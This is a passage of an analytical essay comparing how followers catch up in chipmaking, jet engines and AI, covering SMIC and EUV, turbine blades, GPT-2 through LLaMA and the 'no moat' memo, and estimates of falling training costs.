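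Defects ruin a much smaller share of small chips than of large ones. Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor taken apart and measured in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), has an area of about 1.4 cm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, half of such chips would work. A follower with a mediocre process can therefore sell phones long before it can make large AI chips at a reasonable cost.

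The formula underestimates the share of big chips that can be sold. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips free of them than random scatter would, and designers add spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. Even so, the advantage of a cleaner process grows quickly with chip size.

Engineers reduce the defect density, D, by inspecting wafers, tracing each kind of defect to a manufacturing step and adjusting that step, which often disturbs another. They need many wafers to learn from, and each takes months to finish. So experience accumulates slowly, and mostly in firms that already have customers.

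### Copying a factory that already works

Intel had trouble moving manufacturing processes between its own sites. In the 1980s, when its factories adapted a working process from the development team to local equipment, yields would drop and take a long time to recover. Intel responded with a policy it named "Copy Exactly!", which required a new factory to reproduce the original in every detail that might affect the product, including machine models and settings, chemical suppliers and even the layout of pipes. Engineers needed approval to change anything.

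If Intel had known which details mattered, it could have copied only those. Its engineers had the process documents and could phone the people who wrote them, yet the company did not trust the documents to contain everything. Collins's laser builders were in a similar position. Another explanation is that copying everything is cheaper than running experiments to find out what matters, but in either case nobody had written down a complete recipe.

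The policy also let Intel bring new factories up to the original's yield much faster than before, even though its engineers still did not understand parts of the process. This required a working factory to copy and staff who could go back and forth between the sites, which a rival with only stolen documents would not have.

### How leaders lost their lead

In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips of the day. Only three remain near the frontier: Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and Intel. This is partly because of the skill required, but also because a leading-edge factory now costs $20 billion or more and few firms sell enough chips to pay for one.

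Intel was ahead of everyone for decades but lost its lead in the late 2010s. It had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016 but did not make such chips in large volumes until 2019. Its chief executive at the time, Brian Krzanich, blamed an attempt to shrink too much in one step. TSMC moved in smaller steps and was mass-producing its roughly equivalent 7-nanometre chips in 2018. (These names are marketing labels and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) Intel had money, machines and experienced staff, but its accumulated skill didn't transfer well to a process that differed in too many ways from the last one. Similarly, the Livermore laboratory's access to Los Alamos's documents did not keep its unusual bomb designs from failing.

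Samsung caught up partly by hiring. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which began making 14-nanometre chips at about the same time as TSMC began making its equivalent. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. It is unclear how much he contributed to either firm's progress, because both also hired other experienced engineers and spent heavily.

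Samsung later showed that a firm can be first with a technology and still lose. In 2022 it announced production of 3-nanometre chips with a new type of transistor, months before TSMC introduced its own 3-nanometre process. But Samsung's yields were reportedly poor, and most of the big customers went to TSMC.

### SMIC without the best machines

Chipmakers print patterns on wafers with light, a step called lithography. Kwang and Lee explain the two main methods in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and export restrictions have kept it from selling any to China.

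A factory without EUV can still print fine lines by multi-patterning, building up one layer in several passes. Every extra pass must line up with the others and can introduce defects. Tom's Hardware warned that yield in the wiring layers can collapse abruptly once alignment errors exceed what the design tolerates.

SMIC was about four years behind TSMC well before the United States tightened its chip rules in 2022. TSMC began volume production of 28-nanometre chips in 2011, 16-nanometre chips in 2015 and 7-nanometre chips in 2018. SMIC made 28-nanometre chips in 2015, 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and 7-nanometre chips by 2022. Neither company's first 7-nanometre process used EUV, so a lack of EUV machines does not explain SMIC's delay at that step. The four-year gap is a rough measure of how far a well-funded follower fell behind because it had less skill, fewer customers and less money than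 the leader.

The lag has since grown. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips, with EUV, in 2020. More than five years later, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, was still significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC's lack of EUV machines probably accounts for most of the extra delay.

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner measured the chip's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a process from about 2020. They attribute this to very aggressive multi-patterning, which made N+3 more costly and harder to control. The chip performs about as well as those in three-year-old Android flagship phones. On one common measure, an Apple core designed to save power does 20% more work than the Kirin's fastest core while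 drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though part of that difference comes from Apple's better design. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC, but that its chips may soon be good enough for many uses.

Ahmad and Wagner also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. If Hua Hong succeeds in making these chips, China will have two firms that can, and a restriction on SMIC alone would be much less effective.

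### China's own EUV machine

China is also trying to build the machine it can't buy. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team in Shenzhen finished in early 2025. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

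The team included former ASML engineers working under false names. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' expertise. The team still had trouble with the mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, and the prototype is far larger than ASML's machine. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses for successfully reassembling a part. In effect, the project is trying to rebuild the tacit knowledge it lacks and record it for others to study.

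ASML built its own first EUV prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "just a question of timeline".

Estimates of that timeline vary a lot. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He added that building the machine is not enough, because it must also run stably for long periods. *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) reports a senior Zeiss manager's estimate of about 15 years. Both companies know the technology very well, but both also gain if governments and investors believe it is hard to copy.

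Outsiders are sceptical too. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as 15 watts, compared with several hundred for ASML's production machines. The specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced an older type of lithography machine years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

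China has now made some progress on that older type. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that a state-owned firm in Shanghai had begun making DUV machines of the kind SMIC uses for multi-patterning. Another outlet expected about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making machines that run reliably through thousands of wafers.

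### China's leading chips in late 2026

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050, stacks two layers of active circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 53.5% rise in transistor density. Stacking makes the chip denser without improving the process that prints each layer, so the increase is weak evidence that SMIC is catching up.

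Huawei's AI chips are further from the frontier. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should perform up to 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, according to *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the end of 2024, can perform up to 4.5 quadrillion. The Ascend moves data to and from its memory somewhat faster, which helps with running models. But DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia chips to train its large models.

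Supply is also short. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but admits that Huawei can't make enough even for Chinese customers. Low yields on large chips would cause such a shortage, but so would too few machines or too little memory, and Huawei does not publish its yields. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, is more optimistic. He says in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) that the gap with the frontier "is no longer wide". He cites mature processes, where China has advanced a lot, and steady progress at 14 and 7 nanometres, which TSMC was mass-producing by 2018.

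### Turbine blades

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. With hotter gas, an engine gives more thrust for its weight and burns less fuel. In modern engines, the gas entering the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because cooler air flows through passages inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface.

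Turbine blades must resist creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperature it stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Engine makers avoid this by casting each blade as a single crystal. They pour molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and draw the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage below the blade lets only one crystal grow into it. If the temperature or speed is slightly wrong, stray crystals form and the maker must scrap the blade. The American firm Pratt & Whitney put single-crystal blades into airline service in 1982.

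The hot section (the combustor and turbine) largely determines how long an engine can run between overhauls, and airlines expect thousands of hours. A country can build an engine with impressive thrust that wears out quickly, and nobody will know how quickly until many of them have run for a long time. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with a single engine.

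China has three well-known engine programmes. Its authorities publish little about the two military ones, so their dates are approximate.

| Engine | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| WS-10 | Fighters such as the J-10 and J-16 | Development began in the 1980s. Reliability problems kept China buying Russian engines through the 2010s. Newer fighters now use it widely. |
| WS-15 | The J-20 stealth fighter | Development began in the 1990s. A J-20 flew with two of them in 2023, and outside analysts think production aircraft began to receive them around 2025. |
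| CJ-1000A | The C919 airliner | Engineers ran the first complete engine in 2018 and began flight tests in 2023. At the end of 2025 no airline was using it. |

Comparable Russian and American fighter engines entered service in the mid-1980s, so China took roughly thirty years to match them with an engine its air force would rely on. The American equivalent of China's WS-15 entered service in 2005. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers since 2023 with imported engines, and when the United States suspended exports of those engines for several weeks in 2025, China had no replacement ready.

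### Why imitation got harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use cases like these to dispute a common assumption in international relations, that rising states have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what the leaders paid to invent. They argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China has had much more difficulty matching American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. In an article for War on the Rocks, they explain that very small imperfections can make a whole system fail, and that engineers find them only through years of testing.

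The paper relies on only two cases, a century apart, and the modern one was unfinished at the time of writing. China's air force received its first J-20s in 2017 and has since bought hundreds. Whether this counts as catching up depends on the standard. The J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22, the American fighter it most resembles, and for years it flew with less powerful engines than its designers intended. But a rival might do a lot with a somewhat worse aircraft.

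The Soviet Union's copy of the Rolls-Royce Nene is the obvious counterexample. Britain agreed in 1946 to sell the Soviet Union several dozen jet engines, including the Nene, then among the most powerful in the world. Soviet engineers took them apart, worked out the alloys and had a copy, the RD-45, in production by 1948. This took about two years, half as long as the Soviet atomic bomb project. The RD-45 powered the MiG-15, which alarmed Western pilots over Korea in 1950.

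The Nene was simple enough for its copiers to learn most of what they needed by measuring the parts and analysing the metal. The hardest problem was the heat-resistant alloy in the turbine blades, and the early copies wore out quickly, but a fighter engine of the time did not need a long life. An engineer who cuts up a modern blade can also find its composition and trace its cooling passages, but cannot tell how fast the maker drew it from the furnace or how many blades the maker threw away. China had good examples to study too. It bought Russian fighters with modern engines from the early 1990s, and Western analysts have long suspected that the core of the WS-10 derives from an American-French airliner engine that China imported in the 1980s.

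The comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity, however. In 1946 the Soviet Union had just built aircraft engines in enormous numbers for a world war. China in the 1980s had a much weaker aircraft industry and was recovering from the Cultural Revolution, which had broken up many of its research institutes. A stronger Chinese industry might have copied a modern engine in fifteen years rather than thirty, though probably not in two.

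### What carries over to AI

Each new chip or jet engine has to be made by people with the full skill and equipment, so a country that bought a thousand Nvidia chips or a hundred jet engines would still not be able to make another. But anyone who holds a trained model's weights can copy them. The long leads in chips and engines are therefore relevant to how long a follower takes to learn to train such models itself, but they are not evidence that trained models will stay in a few hands.

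Training resembles chipmaking in some ways. Staff adjust many settings that affect one another, some problems appear only at full scale, and a failed attempt is expensive. But a laboratory's training code, data and records come much closer to a complete description of the process than Intel's documents did, because a computer carries out the steps as written. An outsider who got all of this, along with enough chips, could repeat most of a training run without guessing about physical details such as pipes and chemical suppliers. If stolen, this material should be more useful than the drawings Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

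AI researchers also learn faster. They can test many ideas on small models within days, while a chip engineer may wait months for a wafer and an engine designer may wait years to see how the blades wear. A follower in AI therefore needs less time to gain the same experience, as long as it has the chips for the experiments.

Finally, second-best products are more useful in AI than in chips or jet engines. A turbine blade with a small flaw can destroy an aircraft, and at 0.5 defects per square centimetre a factory loses nearly all of its large chips. A model slightly worse than the leader's can still write software, translate documents or help someone commit fraud. The severe consequences of small errors protected the leads of TSMC and the engine makers. AI developers mostly lack that protection, so leads in training skill should be shorter than leads in chips and engines.

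## From GPT-2 to the "no moat" memo, 2019–2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in coherent paragraphs, but it held back the full model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It published a description of its work and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (weights). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

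By then, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the episode. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, meant to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work because "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release".

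That conclusion is narrow, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. Copiers therefore knew the method and could compare their results with a working example. The full model was also tiny by later standards.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey, describes GPT-2's staged release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. This is close to what Helen Toner later called the adaptation buffer. During the nine months, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research institutions and monitored online forums for signs of abuse. It found people discussing misuse who seemed to lack the skill to carry it out. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any misuse.

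### Two years to match GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Outsiders could pay to use it but could not download it. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced nine GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, within seven months. Researchers elsewhere waited 23 months for an equally good model whose weights they could obtain, Meta's OPT-175B. Cottier knew of only one other open attempt to replicate GPT-3, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and it fell short.

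Cottier concluded that a lack of compute held followers back most, followed by a lack of engineering skill. Data and ideas were much less of a problem, since researchers had published most of the ideas. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 but $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because Meta had newer chips.

He also thought a group could make up for missing skill with money. He estimated that with about $10 million for computing, it could afford failed runs and would need only about four people with two years' experience of large models between them. With $2 million, it would need staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. If these rough estimates are right, lack of know-how was a real barrier to building a model like GPT-3, but a rich company could pay to get past it.

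DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but in Cottier's view they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. This supports the first step of the inevitability argument, that demonstrating a capability prompts others to work on it.

The 23-month gap probably overstates how long it took to acquire the skill. Meta began its main training run in November 2021, a year and a half after OpenAI described GPT-3, and finished it in about two months. Much of the delay occurred because nobody with enough money was trying to build an open copy.

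### What Meta's engineers wrote down

Meta published a 114-page logbook of the OPT-175B work, a rare record of the troubleshooting that research papers leave out. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team largely copied GPT-3's published design and settings to reduce the risk of instability. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, describes the problems the team still ran into. A bug in the code that split the model across many chips wasted some of the early runs. Settings that worked on small models did not always work on the large one, and the engineers abandoned their eleventh full-scale attempt for a twelfth.

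The main run used 992 Nvidia chips, and its machines kept failing. The team restarted training by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines in two months. *OPT-175B*, a technical reference page, estimates that the run was making progress only 52% to 59% of the time. Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, should fall steadily during training, but OPT-175B's sometimes shot up. Zhang and colleagues could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and making smaller adjustments to its weights from there. Some saved copies were already unstable, so the engineers learned to choose a good one by watching two internal signals. They also tried a different training algorithm but switched back when progress stalled.

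This is relational tacit knowledge, like much of what Harry Collins's laser builders knew. Meta's engineers had money, chips and a published recipe, but they still had to work much of this out for themselves. That took them months, though, and the next team could read their published logbook. Companies have since built some of the skill into software. When Meta trained Llama 3, a much larger model, on 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 failures in 54 days, and automatic systems dealt with about 99% of them.

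OPT-175B was a good but imperfect copy of GPT-3. On 16 language tests with no worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. It lagged somewhat further behind when the prompt included worked examples.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies hurried to respond. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size, and that Meta trained the models only on public data. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them.

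The weights soon leaked. The timeline in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, May 2023) dates the leak to 3 March, although Bloomberg's reporters dated it to February. In an earlier case, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first let people use the model online, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

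LLaMA could continue a text but had no training in following instructions. Hobbyists and academics could add that cheaply because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

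W = W₀ + B·A

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021) reports a reduction of up to 10,000 times for GPT-3. The correction also fits in a small file that people can share separately from the model.

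On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that it had trained to follow instructions using the outputs of an OpenAI model. This cost a few hundred dollars. The programmer Eric Wang then used LoRA to do similar training within hours on one gaming graphics card. Vicuna, from a group of universities, cost $300 to train, and Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100. These sums exclude what Meta had spent on LLaMA.

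The results looked impressive. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduces scores from a popular chart in which GPT-4 graded the models' answers against ChatGPT's. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, while Google's chatbot, Bard, scored 93%.

### The memo

Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, drew the obvious conclusion in a memo he posted on an internal system in early April. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified him as the author and reported that colleagues had shared the memo thousands of times. Someone posted it anonymously on a public chat server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May.

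Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, and that open-source developers were "lapping" them. He thought Google's models were still slightly better but that the gap was closing very quickly. He said outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. In his view, the barrier to entry had fallen from the output of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

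Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. He expected small models that developers could improve every few days to overtake giant ones, and thought Google's largest models were slowing it down. He also predicted that open-source alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed course. He argued that secrecy would not help, because researchers regularly left Google for its competitors and took what they knew with them, and that anyone who wanted a model for a forbidden purpose could already download one. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some of its small models and try to lead the open-source community.

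The memo went against Google's direction. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder, the company had told its AI researchers in February to stop sharing their work until it was part of a product.

SemiAnalysis said in its introduction to the memo that it disagreed, as did other researchers it had asked. A couple of months later, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he believed the memo was real. He had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions, and he expected the competitiveness of Google's researchers to push the company to the front. His response expressed confidence more than it rebutted the memo, and the people who built Koala had already given a better answer.

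### What the imitators had copied

Later in May, all seven developers of Koala and one colleague published a test of the approach, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (fragments of text) of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. The raters judged about 70% of the answers from the best imitations to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On its own, this result would have supported Sernau's claim.

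But they also gave the models tests with right and wrong answers, covering general knowledge, coding and factual questions. On every one, broad imitation left the models no better than before, and sometimes worse. Adding more conversations did not help, while starting from a larger LLaMA did. These are the percentages of factual questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
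|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The raters had been responding to style. After imitation training, the model produced a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%, and the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model gave a confident, well-organised and completely wrong explanation of a machine-learning method. GPT-4 made the same mistake as the human raters when it acted as judge, which undermines the chart that had made Vicuna look nearly as good as Bard.

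The last column of the table supports Sernau's argument. The larger model closed more than half of the gap after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble those in the test. That is too few examples to teach it much new knowledge, so they probably helped it use what it already knew. Copying one narrow ability was much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole, which is worrying if that ability is dangerous.

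Gudibande and colleagues tested only small models and a simple imitation method. They expected imitation to work well for a group that already had a strong starting model. Later distillation, with stronger starting models and better training data, passed on more than style.

### Two claims in one memo

Besides its claim about how abilities spread, Sernau's memo made a business claim that no firm could keep a lasting advantage. Gudibande and colleagues' results count against the business claim, since they suggest that a company with a much better pretrained model keeps its lead even when anyone can copy its answers. The researchers thought the vulnerable companies were those that took a freely available model and relied on their own fine-tuning data to stand out.

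The claim about spread was that ordinary people would soon have what the leaders had. This can be true even if the business claim is false, since falling costs help leaders as well as followers. The business claim can also be true when the claim about spread is false, since Google could lose its advantage to OpenAI through departing researchers without hobbyists gaining anything.

The evidence from spring 2023 supports only part of the claim about spread. As with Llama 3 a year later, hobbyists had a finished model but still depended on some company to release better weights for their next big improvement. Sernau did mention that Cerebras, a chip company, had trained a set of open models from scratch, but Cerebras had its own hardware.

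Sernau was right that free models would match the ChatGPT of early 2023, and by late 2026 the best of them were far better. He was wrong that customers would refuse to pay for closed models and that small models would overtake giant ones, since the strongest systems were still closed and expensive to build. That August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted critics who said Google was losing senior staff and had to catch up on frontier coding. Their criticism fits Sernau's warning about departing researchers better than his warning about open source.

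## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The hobbyists of spring 2023 needed only a few hundred dollars because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. A group that wants to train a comparable model itself has to wait until it can afford to, and how long that takes depends on how quickly the cost falls. GPT-3 gives a rough idea of the rate. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2x a year.

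### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues, whose paper Heim and Pilz summarised for a wider audience, divide training into two steps. The developer spends money on computing, then turns the computing into a model:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h improves when chips provide more operations per dollar. The function f_a improves with algorithmic efficiency, when better methods get more performance out of the same number of operations. Composing them gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), the performance that a given investment can buy.

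Because every developer goes through both steps, the yearly gains multiply. In the ImageNet example, computing per dollar rose 1.4x a year and the computing needed fell 2.5x a year, so the cost should have fallen about 3.6x a year, or 160x over four years. The actual fall was at least 200x, which is close to that estimate given that both rates are rough averages.

### Who gains from the fall

Each gain in efficiency reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, which is the access effect, and increases the performance a given investment can achieve, which is the performance effect. Poorer developers reach an old capability while richer ones move on to better models, so their order stays the same.

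Poorer developers can catch up with richer ones if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer do much better than a poorer one. A leader's advantage lasts longer in fields such as financial trading, where a developer with even a slightly better model can take most of the reward.

This simple version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop all three assumptions. Published weights let poorer groups skip the cost of training, but dropping the other two assumptions favours the leaders. The biggest investors have raised their spending fastest. They also hire many of the people who find better methods, and they have become reluctant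 to publish. Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency gains at the frontier now spread mainly when employees change companies.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by about 3x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that relates a model's loss L, its error in predicting text, to its number of parameters N and the amount of text D it trained on:

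L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text, and that this effect grows by a fixed percentage each year. The formula fitted best when the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from better post-training.

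Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and got about 6x. They combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k·log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate of k, 0.168 on average, comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama, since those models were built with the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

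The estimate's weak point is k, which comes from only twelve models in three generations. The first two Llama generations each imply a similar rate, 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x. With this uncertainty included, the estimate ranges from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given test score falls after a model first reaches that score. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line, and 57x a year on an average weighted towards the more reliable lines.

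Individual trend lines ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, so a few odd models can have a large effect. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass one of the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less compute, and algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Readers of the post also objected that later models are trained more heavily for the tests and use more compute to answer each question. The analyst's overall guess was 20x, with a range of 2x to 200x.

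One comparison in MIRI's full post is easier to interpret than the averages. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher despite using about a tenth of the training compute. Because one company was improving on its own model, the comparison shows how fast methods can improve but not how fast they spread to others.

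### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates partly measure different things. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of models that have already reached it. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation because they wanted to measure improvements in methods. The MIRI analyst included them because followers will distil whenever they can, which is reasonable for predicting how fast capabilities spread. But part of the 16x or 57x then comes from help that a leader can restrict by limiting access to its models.

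Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the saving looks like a better algorithm. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, such as carefully filtered or artificially generated text.

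Some methods also help big developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000x gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and these inventions accounted for less than 10x of the gain. Adding inventions they had not tested themselves would still leave the total below 100x.

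They think the rest of the gain appears only at large scale. In their comparison, the LSTM, an older type of neural network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that 88% of the gain they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both grow with scale, so a small group that adopts a leader's method may save much less than the leader did.

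This would slow the access effect, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion extrapolates their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Small groups also have more trouble discovering methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a piece for Epoch AI by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

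The 3x estimate has a more basic problem, which Epoch AI's writer, who worked on the estimate, accepts. Its formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress could perhaps be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. That seems sensible given the poor evidence, since most estimation methods give a rate of several times a year but none can reliably distinguish 4x from 20x.

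### A worked example

Suppose training a model with some capability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the training costs $100 million divided by r^t. A group with a budget of B can afford it after ln($100 million/B)/ln(r) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows this number of years for three rates of algorithmic progress, first alone and then with computing per dollar also rising 1.4x a year.

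| Algorithmic progress | Cost after two years | Wait with $5 million | Cost after two years, with cheaper chips | Wait with $5 million, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | $11 million | 2.7 years | $5.6 million | 2.1 years |
| 6x a year | $2.8 million | 1.7 years | $1.4 million | 1.4 years |
| 16x a year | $0.4 million | 1.1 years | $0.2 million | 1.0 year |

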